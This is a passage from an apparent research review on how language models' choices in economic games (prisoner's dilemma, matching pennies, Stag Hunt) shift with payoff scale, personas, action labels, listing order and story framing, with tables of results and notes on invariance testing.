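Grok's cooperation rate also changes erratically with scale. It was 88% at a scale of 10, 65% at 100 and 87% at 1,000. The dip at 100 appears in all five languages, though it is small in Chinese. In English, Grok cooperated on practically every move at 10 and at 1,000 but on only 72% of moves at 100. A similar dip appears at 0.5 in every language. Grok seems to be reacting to particular numbers, or to how they appear in the prompt, since a simple attitude to high or low stakes would not make cooperation fall at 100 and recover at 1,000.

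### Personas that work backwards

The scale also changed the effect of the personas. The next table shows each model's cooperation rate when the prompt called it cooperative minus its rate when the prompt called it selfish, in percentage points. A negative number means that the model cooperated more when called selfish.

| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
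| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −91 | −68 |

At the two smallest scales, where no printed penalty exceeds 1, five of the six models cooperated more when given the "selfish" persona. At larger scales, the persona shifted Claude and Gemini 3.5 in the expected direction but made almost no difference to GPT. For the sixth model, the cooperative persona raised cooperation by at least 55 points at every scale.

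Decimal points alone can't be the cause. Claude's difference rises from −23 points at a scale of 0.1 to +21 at 0.25, even though most of the penalties at 0.25 (0, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5) still have decimals.

Claude has a small range in the first table, and so looks like the most stable of the five models, only because of this reversal. At the two smallest scales, Claude cooperated on roughly 28% of moves as a cooperative player and 50% as a selfish one. At the other scales, the figures were about 52% and 32%. Each persona's cooperation rate changed by around 20 points, but in opposite directions, so the average rose by only about 3.

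### How averaging hides the effect

Changes also cancel out between models. Between scales of 0.25 and 2, Gemini's cooperation rate fell by 16 points, while Grok's rose by nearly 10 and Claude's by 7. The average over all five models changed by less than 1 point. In six of the ten pairs of models, the two rates tend to move in opposite directions as the scale changes. Testing more games would only give a more precise estimate of this average, which doesn't describe any of the models.

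Han and colleagues also analyzed how the average rates vary across combinations of model, language and scale. A response to scale shared by all five models accounts for 5.8% of the variation, and differences in how the models respond to scale account for 17.9%. Without Grok, the shared response can't be distinguished from chance in this analysis, although each of the other four models still responds to scale in its own way. So the study supports the claim that these models' choices depend on the size of the numbers, but not a general rule such as "higher stakes make models more cooperative".

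In a formal test, the effect of scale also depended on language in every model. For example, as the scale rose from 0.01 to 0.5, Claude's cooperation fell from 65% to 33% in French but rose from 35% to 48% in Arabic. Each of these rates comes from only 40 games, so chance affects them more. Cooperation rates varied most across scales in English for four of the five models, and Grok's range in English was 86 points.

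### What might cause it

Han and colleagues offer four explanations, which could all be true at once, and suggest an experiment for each.

The story, persona and goal in the prompt stay the same when the payoffs are rescaled, so rescaling may change how much the models rely on the numbers relative to the words. The persona results fit this idea loosely, since the persona's effect does depend on the scale. But if small numbers simply made the models rely more on the words, a cooperative persona should raise cooperation most at the smallest scales, where it instead lowered cooperation for Claude and Gemini. Removing the story or the persona while keeping the same penalties would show how much they matter.

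Another explanation is that a model processes numbers as tokens, and a decimal such as 0.06 breaks into different tokens from a whole number such as 6. Payoffs below 1 are also rare in texts about rewards, so a model has been trained on few examples of them. This would be consistent with the effects being concentrated at small scales.

This explanation has had only one small test so far. Han and colleagues added a third decimal place to Gemini's penalties, so that 0.20 became 0.200. The extra zero changed cooperation by 0.7 points at a scale of 0.1 and by 1.1 points at a scale of 1, while going from 0.1 to 1 in the three-decimal format changed it by 9.6 points. The extra zero is clearly not the cause, but 0.20 and 0.200 are both small decimals, so the test does not rule out most of the explanation. Writing the same amounts in words or in scientific notation would be a better test.

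Models may also differ because of post-training, the stage after text prediction in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. In support of this, Han and colleagues cite Qwen and Grok, which reverse the persona at every scale. They suggest comparing a model whose weights are public before and after this stage. Some forms of post-training could teach invariance. *GIFT* (2026) trains models on games, and transforms the payoffs of well-known matrix games without changing their equilibria so that the models learn to attend to relative payoffs. If only some developers do this, their models will respond to scale differently from others.

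Finally, the models may have learned from human writing that large numbers matter more. If so, they learned a distorted version of the human pattern, because people usually respond modestly to higher stakes and tend to shift in one direction within a given game. Han and colleagues propose a version without numbers, in which the prompt only ranks the outcomes from best to worst. This would show whether the models' behaviour depends on numbers.

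Another possibility, not on their list, is that the models sometimes misread penalties as rewards. Option B, which counts as cooperation, would then seem to give a higher reward whatever the other player does, so a selfish player should choose it. This would explain why selfish personas often raise the measured rate of cooperation. The Arabic and Chinese prompts make this mistake easy, because they list penalties but tell the model to maximise its reward.

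Han and colleagues themselves guess that Qwen and Grok were confused by the word "cooperative", because a suspect under interrogation can cooperate with a partner or with the police. Neither idea explains why the confusion should depend on the scale of the payoffs. Their data checks confirm that the software recorded the penalties correctly, but don't show that the models understood them. Asking each model which outcome it would prefer would be a cheap first step, since the whole study cost less than $160.

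### A study in which scaling made no difference

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested the same kind of change and found no qualitative effect. Their models played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar the other player's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%. Each player earned 2 points if both cooperated and 1 point if both defected. If only one player defected, that player earned 3 points and the other earned none.

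Most models defected at low similarity and cooperated at high similarity. Many reasoned roughly as follows. If I cooperate, the other player will do the same with probability b, the similarity score, and will otherwise defect, so I can expect 2b points. If I defect, the other player will defect too, and I get 1 point. Cooperating is therefore better when 2b > 1, that is, when similarity is above 50%. Multiplying the payoffs by 10 gives 20b > 10, which has the same threshold. When Kundu and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by 3 and by 10, the models behaved much as before.

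The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kundu and colleagues tested only whole-number payoffs at the original scale and above, where Han and colleagues also found smaller effects. Between scales of 1 and 10, no model in Han and colleagues' study changed its cooperation by more than 7 points. This comparison does not help explain the results at scales below 1.

The choice of models also matters. Kundu and colleagues included Grok 4.20 in their main experiment but not in their scaling test, so that test left out the model with by far the largest effect in the other study. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model in both scaling tests, and its overall range was the smallest of the five.

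Reasoning is probably the most interesting difference. Kundu and colleagues asked their models to reason in writing before answering, and a model that writes down 20b > 10 can then cancel the factor of 10. Han and colleagues' models had to answer at once. But the tasks also differed. Kundu and colleagues' models played one round to earn points, while Han and colleagues' models played ten rounds to avoid penalties, and the version where scaling had no effect had no interrogation story or persona. The results therefore don't show that reasoning made the models stable. Kundu and colleagues did test one Gemini model without written reasoning, and it still cooperated more at high similarity, but they ran that test only with the original payoffs. Running Han and colleagues' ten scales with and without reasoning would show whether reasoning makes the difference.

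Kundu and colleagues' test could also have missed moderate effects. They collected ten replies for each model at each level of similarity, and a rate based on ten choices has a standard error of about 16 percentage points when the true rate is near 50%. A change as large as Gemini's 19 points in the other study could easily go unnoticed at any one level, but a change as large as Grok's could not.

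They also ran a test close to the version without numbers that Han and colleagues propose. When the prompt only ranked the outcomes, the models showed the same general pattern, with less cooperation at intermediate levels of similarity. Their written reasoning shows that this happened because they made up payoffs to fit the ranking, usually the standard ones for a prisoner's dilemma, and calculated with those. Models that reason may therefore still base their decisions on numbers when the prompt contains none.

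### Payoff shifts

There is very little evidence on how prompted models respond when a researcher adds a constant to every payoff, and no study appears to have tested this directly on a model that wasn't fine-tuned to solve games. Nie and colleagues ran the direct test on models they had fine-tuned for that purpose, but they report the result together with the result for scaling. (They also use "payoff shift" to mean drawing the payoffs from a bell curve, which is a different test.)

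Scaling tests can't show how a player responds to shifted payoffs, because the two changes reveal different mistakes. Suppose a player chooses between payoffs of 3 and 1 with probabilities proportional to them, so it picks the better one 75% of the time. Multiplying both payoffs by 10 doesn't change that rate, but adding 10 to both makes them 13 and 11, which lowers it to 54%. A player whose choices depend only on the difference between the payoffs would respond to the multiplication but not to the addition.

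Kundu and colleagues come closest. They gave each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperated, and 7 in another version. This bonus leaves best responses unchanged, because defecting still earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) calls games that differ only in such a bonus strategically equivalent.

Yet with the bonus, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost all the time once similarity reached 10% to 30%. Judged by Nash equilibrium, this is a failure of invariance. But these models were treating the other player's choice as linked to their own, and on that view the bonus matters. With 3 extra points, two cooperators earn 5 each, so the condition for cooperating becomes 5b > 1 and the threshold falls from 50% to 20%. The models' choices therefore changed in the direction their reasoning required. Kundu and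 colleagues did not test adding the same constant c to every payoff. That would be a fair test of these models on either view, because the condition would become 2b + c > 1 + c, which leaves the threshold at 50%.

Shifts that cross zero are an even larger gap, because multiplying by a positive number never turns a gain into a loss, so none of the scaling experiments tests them. Subtracting 2 from payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 gives 1, 0, −1 and −2. Mutual defection then changes from a gain of 1 to a loss of 1, although the game is the same. If a model's choices changed, the cause could be the minus signs or the unfamiliar numbers. Adding 2 instead, which gives 5, 4, 3 and 2, would help separate these causes, because it changes every number by the same amount without making any of them negative.

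## How labels, listing order and story change the choices of language models

Payoff scaling changes the numbers in a prompt, but a researcher can also keep the numbers and rename the actions, reorder them or change the story around them. Foster tested new names, new orders and rescaled prizes in a version of matching pennies that economists had already tried on people. His results also show a problem with averaging over many versions of the prompt, the usual precaution against such effects.

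### A prize that should change only the opponent's play

In Foster's game, Row picks Top or Bottom while Column picks Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's prize first and Column's second.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

The base prize u is $10, $100 or $1,000, and the multiplier k is 2, 4 or 8. Row wants Top-Left or Bottom-Right, and Column wants to avoid both. Raising k increases only Row's prize for Top-Left.

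Suppose Row plays Top with probability x. Column then earns (2 − x)u on average from Left and (1 + x)u from Right, which are equal at x = 1/2. Since k appears in neither expression, Row should play Top half the time however large the prize for Top-Left is. If Column plays Left with probability y, Row earns (1 + (k − 1)y)u on average from Top and (2 − y)u from Bottom, which are equal at y = 1/k. Column should play Left with probability 1/2 when k is 2, 1/4 when k is 4 and 1/8 when k is 8.

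Raising k changes Column's equilibrium strategy but not Row's, so it doesn't preserve the game's solution. It works like an invariance test for a model playing Row and is a negative control for a model playing Column, whose answer should change.

Foster named the actions with the letter pairs J and F, K and Q, and W and Z. For each pair he used both ways of assigning the letters to the actions and both listing orders, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of every game. The opponent's letters and order changed along with them. The three models with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) played both with and without written reasoning. The three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) always reasoned first. The prompt described a single round against "another participant" and did not mention equilibrium or randomizing.

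### Row follows its own prize

The table shows how often (in percent) each model chose Top as Row and Left as Column when it reasoned before answering, averaged over the 12 versions and the three base prizes.

| | Top, k = 2 | Top, k = 4 | Top, k = 8 | Left, k = 2 | Left, k = 4 | Left, k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.7 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 49.7 | 19.4 | 16.7 |
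| GPT-6 Luna | 49.7 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 47.8 | 33.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.9 | 63.9 | 98.9 | 51.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 50.2 | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 49.3 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 50.1 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 50.1 | 47.4 | 46.9 |

As Row, every model chose Top more often when Top's prize was larger. Foster measures this with the slope of Top's share against the natural logarithm of k. Equilibrium requires a slope of 0, but the six models' slopes run from 0.33 to 0.36, so each doubling of k raised Top's share by about 24 percentage points on average.

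In the sample of replies that Foster read, most of Qwen3.8's replies as Row treated Column's two actions as equally likely. If they are, Top earns (k + 1)u/2 and Bottom earns 3u/2, so Top is better when k exceeds 2 and the two actions tie at k = 2. Gemini's predictions in the two roles contradicted each other. As Row, it usually judged that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would choose Top for the large prize, so it always played Right when k was 4 or 8. Row's best response to that Column player is Bottom.

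People make the same mistake. When the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt ran this game in 2001 with the payoff ratios of k = 8, 96% of their subjects in Row's position chose Top, compared with 95% to 99.7% for the models. But the resemblance depends on the set-up. When the three open models had to answer immediately, Gemma's slope was still 0.34, but Qwen's (0.12) and Nemotron's (0.03) did not differ reliably from 0. Gemini may also have recognized the experiment. At the $100 base prize, it named Goeree or Holt in 42% of its replies as Row at k = 4 and in 27% at k = 8.

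These answers deviate from equilibrium but hardly depend on how the game is presented. Foster tested whether answers differed across the 12 versions at k = 4 and k = 8, for Gemma as Column and for the commercial models in both roles. He found a significant difference in 3 of 42 cases, about as many as expected by chance. These models would therefore have done well on a test that only renamed and reordered the actions.

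### An average of one half without mixing

At k = 2, no model in the table was mixing as Row, although every model appears to have found the equilibrium in both roles. Gemma always chose the first-listed action, as described earlier, and the other models nearly always did: Qwen in 1,432 of 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 of 1,440, and each commercial model in at least 348 of 360.

Foster points out that the average at k = 2 would have been one half for any model at all. When k is 2, exchanging Top with Bottom and Left with Right leaves the table of prizes as it was. Take the version in which J stands for Top and comes first, and the version in which J stands for Bottom and comes first. With the opponent's letters changed in parallel, the model receives exactly the same text in both. If it answers J in a share r of its replies to that text, Top's share is r in one version and 1 − r in the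 other, and

(r + (1 − r)) / 2 = 1/2

whatever r is. The average contains no information about the model.

At k = 4 the two actions are no longer interchangeable, but a biased model can still match the equilibrium probability on average. When Gemma answered without reasoning at the $100 base prize, it chose Top in every reply to the six versions that listed Top first and in no reply to the six that listed it second, so its average was exactly the equilibrium probability of 50.0%. Nemotron's immediate answers barely responded to the prizes in either role, yet its choices as Row resembled equilibrium play even more closely, with a slope close to 0 and shares of Top of 54% and 55% at k = 4 and k = 8. Its choices as Column reveal the lack of response, because it played Left 55% and 54% of the time at those values, where equilibrium requires 25% and 12.5%.

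A comparison with real randomizing shows what the average misses. Foster also gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, which they could use or ignore. At k = 2, Gemma's share of Top as Row was 50.0% without the tool and 51.0% with it. The rate at which two of its replies to the same prompt agreed fell from 100% to 50%. Only the second figure reveals that the model had started to mix. (The tool did not teach it the equilibrium. At k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma requested a number in just 7% of its decisions and went on choosing Top.)

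Foster calculated how much an opponent could gain by learning a model's choice patterns for each version of the prompt. Without the random-number tool, the gain ranged from 16% of the opponent's equilibrium payoff against Gemini to 56% against Nemotron, the model that relied most on listing order when it reasoned.

The same thing happened when Foster removed the game and asked only for one of two letters, to be chosen with a stated probability. At a probability of one half, Gemini chose the letter named in the instruction 51% of the time overall, but 35% of the time when that letter was listed first and 67% when it was listed second. Gemini therefore favored the second position here, although it had almost always taken the first in the game at k = 2, so a model's position bias in one prompt does not reliably predict its bias in another.

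Researchers who vary the presentation at random run into this problem whenever they report only the average. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes a typical precaution: each trial uses one of six letter pairs, and the order of the options is redrawn every round, so that neither labels nor position can account for the cooperation observed. This does stop a bias from favoring cooperation over defection. It doesn't stop the bias from pulling both toward the middle. Suppose position decides a share b of a model's moves, and the model cooperates at rate c in the rest. With the order randomized, the measured rate is

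(1 − b)c + b/2

If b is 0.4, a true rate of 90% appears as 74% and a true rate of 10% appears as 26%. The difference between two games with these rates shrinks from 80 percentage points to 48, so a reader may conclude that the model is only moderately sensitive to the payoffs.

Averages over time can mislead in the same way. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small open models play ten-round games and measured how often each player changed its action from one round to the next. Even in Harmony, where each player has one action that is always best, both players switched actions after every round in 591 of 600 pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B that could not exchange messages. Each of those players chose each action five times, so its average looks like an even random mix even though its choices were perfectly predictable.

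Comparing the versions before averaging them, as an earlier section did for Gemma, reveals a position bias and requires no new data.

### Telling position from letter

A model that always answers "J" may be favoring the letter J or whichever action is listed first. One change of presentation isn't enough to identify the cause. Suppose the original prompt lists Top first, labeled J, and Bottom second, labeled F, and three players all choose Top. One always takes the first-listed action, one always answers "J", and one chooses based on the payoffs.

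| Change to the prompt | Takes the first-listed | Always says J | Goes by the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order; Top remains J | Bottom | Top | Top |
| Exchange the letters; Top remains first | Top | Bottom | Top |
| Do both | Bottom | Bottom | Top |

Reversing the listing order detects only position bias, and exchanging the letters detects only letter bias. Making both changes at once detects either bias but doesn't show which one is present. It is easy to make both changes by accident. If a prompt calls the actions "row 1" and "row 2", swapping the payoffs of the two rows changes each action's position and name.

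Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, tested renaming and reordering the actions separately. They used three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, which played small games with hidden information, such as simplified poker. They note that a player who always picks the same name gets a perfect score on the reordering test. In four of the five games, renaming the actions shifted the three models' choices by a total variation distance of up to 0.19, 0.21 and 0.38, whereas two runs of an unchanged game never differed by more than 0.10.

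Foster's 12 versions include every combination, so they separate the two biases. Each figure in the next table is the percentage of replies that chose the option named in the column heading. A model without the relevant bias would score 50.

| Model and mode | First-listed | J rather than F | K rather than Q | W rather than Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, immediate | 58.7 | 35.5 | 64.7 | 52.4 |
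| Gemma 4, immediate | 78.4 | 54.1 | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| Nemotron 3.5, immediate | 49.9 | 49.7 | 56.2 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3.8, reasoning | 60.9 | 47.6 | 49.9 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 4, reasoning | 65.7 | 50.1 | 49.5 | 48.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5, reasoning | 81.9 | 50.0 | 48.7 | 47.5 |

Nemotron is the most striking case. When it answered without reasoning, it had no preference for either position but chose Z almost three times as often as W. After reasoning, it had almost no preference between the letters but took the first-listed action 82% of the time. A researcher who tested only the letters or only the listing order would have missed one of these changes and misjudged the effect of reasoning.

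With reasoning, listing order affected Gemma's and Qwen's choices mostly in games where the payoffs made the two actions nearly equally good. Letter preferences also persist in other settings. When Sobotka and colleagues switched the order of two actions called A and B in a repeated game, the extra probability stayed on A.

### Biases of older models

Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024) set out to separate these effects in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*. They tested four models that are now old in the prisoner's dilemma and in Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by cooperating but a hunter who cooperates alone gets nothing. They called the actions A and B, and varied the listing order, which letter stood for cooperation, and whether the prompt told each player to put its own gain or the common gain first. This made 16 prompts per game, and each model answered every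 prompt 100 times.

The first two columns below give their results for Stag Hunt, in percent, when the models answered without reasoning. The last two columns are calculated from the first two by averaging.

| Model | Chose A when A came first | Chose A when A came second | Chose the first-listed | Chose A overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.1 | 0.0 | 84 | 34 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.5 | 45.6 | 40 | 36 |
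| GPT-4o | 25.0 | 73.9 | 26 | 49 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.9 | 50.0 | 75 | 75 |

GPT-4o had a clear bias toward the second position and none toward a letter. GPT-3.5 favored the first position and the letter B, so it always chose B when B came first. Llama favored both the first position and the letter A.

In the prisoner's dilemma, Llama always chose A when A was listed first. When B was listed first, it chose A if the prompt told it to prioritize its own gain and B if the prompt told it to prioritize the common gain. Its choices were the same whichever letter stood for cooperation, so Llama did not use the payoffs.

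Herr and colleagues call the effect of the instruction a behavioral bias. An instruction to value the common gain should change how often a model cooperates, but not how often it answers A, because cooperation was labeled A in half of their prompts and B in the other half. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 answered A in 30% of prisoner's dilemma replies when told to favor its own gain and in 78% when told to favor the common gain, so it had apparently associated the instruction with a letter.

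Their third effect, payoff bias, is a tendency to go for the cell with the largest possible gain without considering the other player's likely move. GPT-4 Turbo with reasoning chose A in 74% of Stag Hunt replies when A was the cooperative action and in 15% when B was. Its choice followed the payoffs when the letters were swapped, as an invariance test requires. Swapping letters and positions can't detect this poor rule because it depends only on the payoffs, so a researcher has to change the game to find it.

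When a model's bias pointed away from the correct action, its accuracy was on average 16 to 34 percentage points lower than when the bias pointed toward it. Some of that gap arises because the same replies determined both the accuracy and the direction of each bias. Asking for reasoning narrowed the gap for three of the models and widened it for GPT-4 Turbo.

Herr and colleagues also warn about comparisons with people. In a game like Stag Hunt, human subjects chose the cooperative action, B, more often than A, and so did GPT-4o. When the researchers made B the selfish action, GPT-4o still chose B more often, so its resemblance to the human subjects did not come from a preference for cooperation.

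### Amounts that act like labels

Foster used three base prizes, which in effect repeats the scaling test of the previous section with different models. Multiplying every prize by ten changed each model's average share by at most 4.4 percentage points in either role. This agrees with Han and colleagues' experiments, where most of the effect of scale appeared among payoffs below 1, since Foster's prizes are all whole dollars and the smallest is $10.

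A measure of the overall trend also misses a rise that reverses as the prize grows. At k = 8, Gemma, answering immediately as Column, chose Left 21% of the time with a base prize of $10, 40% with $100 and 25% with $1,000. For GPT-6 Luna, which reasoned first, the share rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 19%. Foster concludes that the amount of money affects these choices the same way a letter or listing order does, not as an incentive. Grok's dip at one payoff scale in Han and colleagues' experiments looks like the same phenomenon.

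### The same payoffs in a different story

Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure*, kept the payoffs fixed and changed the setting. They placed four games in five stories, including a meeting between the heads of two firms and a conversation between friends "aiming for a compromise". GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 each played every combination 300 times, for a single round. The payoffs to a player who meets a cooperator or a defector are:

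| Game | Cooperate: meets cooperator / defector | Defect: meets cooperator / defector |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 / 2 | 10 / 3 |
| Snowdrift (chicken) | 5 / 3 | 10 / 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 10 / 2 | 5 / 3 |
| Harmony | 10 / 3 | 5 / 2 |

Lorè and Heydari published the cooperation rates as charts. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) estimated the percentages for the business and friendship stories from the heights of the bars. Each pair below lists the business percentage first and the friendship percentage second.

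| Game | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | LLaMa-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9 → 32 | 0 → 99 | 3 → 91 |
| Snowdrift | 13 → 34 | 0 → 99 | 14 → 93 |
| Stag Hunt | 17 → 34 | 82 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
| Harmony | 19 → 43 | 100 → 100 | 86 → 100 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the friendship story took GPT-4 from never cooperating to almost always cooperating. In a separate run, Lorè and Heydari asked it to explain its choice. GPT-4 wrote that the friends would meet only once in this way. Game theorists regard this as a reason to defect, but GPT-4 gave it as a reason to cooperate, because a friend who defects has no later chance to repair the damage. It also wrote that "going with the choice that reflects mutual benefit and shared values is prudent". Lorè and Heydari caution that such an explanation may not match the process that produced the choice.

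Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues propose a benchmark built on such comparisons. Their robustness score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a model's choices under two stories, so a score of 1 means that the story made no difference. With more than two stories, the score uses the pair that differs most. They ran no models themselves. They reconstructed the rates from charts and shrank every effect by 30% to see whether the conclusion would survive. Their headline results, a robustness score of 0.783 and a 30.7-point rise in cooperation among friends, include this shrinking. Without it, the reconstructed rates give a score of about 0.69 and a rise of about 44 points.

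The 30% margin is arbitrary and does not estimate the error in reading the charts. The published interval for the rise, 29.7 to 31.6 points, covers only the sampling error in the reconstructed counts, so it greatly understates the real uncertainty and excludes the unshrunken figure. The change from 0% to 99% is large enough to be clear despite errors in reading the charts.

By this score GPT-3.5 is the most robust of the three models, at 0.967 after shrinking, compared with 0.651 for GPT-4. It is also the worst player. In Harmony, where cooperating is always better, it cooperated 19% of the time in one story and 43% in the other. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues say that robustness differs from competence and that a model can be invariant because it ignores the game.

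### Why a story can matter when a letter should not

Renaming an action from F to J gives a player no information about the opponent or the stakes. A story may give both kinds of information, so a change in behavior between stories is harder to count as an error than a change between labels. In games where players want to match, though, even an arbitrary label can help them choose the same action.

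A story can change what a player expects the other to do. In Stag Hunt, if the other player cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 2 + 8q and defecting earns 3 + 2q, so cooperating is better when q is above 1/6. Someone who trusts a friend more than a rival firm has a good reason to cooperate with the friend. This could explain the Stag Hunt results but not the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever q is. In Snowdrift the two formulas are swapped, so a player who wants points should cooperate only when q is below 1/6. Trusting a friend is then a reason to defect, but GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 moved strongly toward cooperation.

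A story can also change what a player wants. If friends care about each other, the points in the table no longer describe their preferences, so they are playing a different game. But concern for a friend's points doesn't fully explain the result. In this prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 10 points in total, while a defector and a cooperator earn 12. A player who valued both people's points equally and confidently expected the friend to cooperate would therefore defect. GPT-4's near-universal cooperation looks more like following a norm about how friends behave, one strongly suggested by the words "aiming for a compromise".

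Whether that counts as a failure depends on the instructions. Lorè and Heydari told GPT-4 to maximize its gains. If that is taken literally, the points in the prompt are the payoffs, and cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma is a mistake whatever the story. But the prompt also cast the model as a friend looking for a compromise, so it had to choose which instruction to follow. People respond to such cues too. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues note that psychologists have found that cooperation in the same prisoner's dilemma depends on whether its name suggests a community or a market.

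To separate these explanations, an experimenter could ask the model to predict the friend's move, which would show whether the story had changed its expectations. The experimenter could also tell the model in every story that a coin flip decides the other player's move. This would fix its expectations at one half, so any remaining difference in its choices between stories would have to come from its aims or from a direct response to the words.

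## Whether a system that does not solve games can pass

A player who gives every action the same probability has an invariance error of zero, even though it ignores the payoffs. In a game with five actions per player, it gives each action a probability of 0.2 in any order, and this stays the same when a researcher doubles the payoffs or adds 10 to them. A strategy distance, which detected the always-first model in matching pennies, doesn't detect this player, because its strategies are the same before and after each change. When Nie and colleagues scored this strategy on random 5×5 games, it solved 4% of them.

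### A rule of thumb that also passes

Pure maximin at least uses the payoffs. The row player picks the row whose worst payoff is highest, and the column player picks the column in which the row player's best payoff is lowest. In the worked example, [[3, −1], [−2, 1]], the worst payoffs in the two rows are −1 and −2, so the row player picks row 1. The row player's best payoffs in the two columns are 3 and 1, so the column player picks column 2.

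Reordering the table doesn't change which action the rule selects, because each row keeps its worst payoff. Doubling every payoff and adding 5 turns worst payoffs of −1 and −2 into 3 and 1, so row 1 still ranks first. The invariance error is therefore zero, except when two rows or columns tie. The two rows have the same worst payoff in about 7% of random 2×2 tables with whole numbers from −9 to 9. In those tables, a rule that picks the first row listed fails the reordering test, while a rule that splits the probability evenly passes.

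Maximin picks a single action, so it finds an exact equilibrium only if the table has a saddle point, a cell that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. In a 2×2 table without ties, a given cell is a saddle point if it is below its row neighbor and above its column neighbor, which is true in one of the six possible orders of the three numbers. There are four cells and never more than one saddle point, so the chance that the table has one is 4/6. For 5×5 tables like those of Nie and colleagues, the same reasoning gives at most about 6%. Maximin solved 28% of them, so most of its successes were probably near-equilibria that passed the 0.90 threshold.

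The table gives the percentage of games solved by both rules and by Nie and colleagues' supervised model.

| Size of game | Even mix | Pure maximin | Supervised model, first reply | Supervised model, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 18 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| 3×3 | 4 | 74 | 84 | 97 |
| 4×4 | 16 | 38 | 49 | 78 |
| 5×5 | 4 | 28 | 33 | 61 |
| 6×6 | 8 | 28 | 23 | 50 |
| 7×7 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 32 |

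Maximin gives one answer per game, so the fair comparison is with the model's first reply. On games of 5×5 and larger, their scores are within five percentage points of each other, a difference that could easily be chance with 50 games per size. The model can't simply be playing maximin, because it solved every 2×2 game and maximin solved only 72% of them. But a model that had learned only maximin would have passed the invariance tests and, with a single reply, done about as well as this model on the larger games. It would also have ignored the dominated actions in the padding experiment.

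### Networks that pass before any training

It is even possible to make an arbitrary system pass. The averaging procedure that Duan and colleagues describe runs a predictor f on every reordering τ of a game A, undoes each reordering in the answer, and takes the mean:

averaged answer = average over all τ of τ⁻¹(f(τ(A)))

Every reordering of the game produces the same set of answers, so in their average each action keeps the same probability wherever it is listed. For the always-first model, the procedure puts each action first equally often, so the average gives every action equal probability. A very poor player can therefore pass the reordering test perfectly without learning anything about games.

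Sorting takes less computation than averaging, which needs 14,400 runs for a 5×5 game. A program can sort the actions by a property that doesn't depend on their position, give the sorted table to the predictor, and then restore the original order in the answer. Liu and colleagues built a baseline network that sorts actions by average payoff. On two-player games with 16 actions each and payoffs of typical size 1, one player could gain 0.28 by deviating from the network's answers. With an ordinary network that didn't sort, the gain was 0.39, so respecting the symmetry helped somewhat. With the best network in the comparison, it was only 0.024.

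That network was Liu and colleagues' own NfgTransformer, which needs neither averaging nor sorting. It represents each action by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and all the embeddings start at zero, so they contain no trace of which action came first. The network then repeats three operations:

1. For each cell of the table, combine the embeddings of the actions that meet there with the players' payoffs.
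2. Update each action's embedding with a weighted average over all the cells in which that action appears.
3. Update each action's embedding again with a weighted average over the embeddings of all actions.

The weights in these averages depend on the contents of the cells and embeddings, not their positions. The same small network then converts each embedding into a score, and the scores become probabilities. Swapping two rows therefore swaps the two corresponding embeddings and their probabilities. This holds regardless of training, so an untrained network with random parameters has zero reordering error even though its strategies are arbitrary.

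An older design also removes payoff shifts and payoff scaling. Marris, Gemp and colleagues (2022), in *Turbocharging Solution Concepts*, describe a neural equilibrium solver that subtracts the average payoff from each player's table, then rescales the table to a fixed overall size. For the worked example, this gives roughly [[1.43, −0.65], [−1.17, 0.39]]. Doubling the payoffs and adding 5 gives [[11, 3], [1, 7]], which the same steps convert to the same four numbers. Since the network receives identical inputs, it must give identical answers, whether those answers are good or bad.

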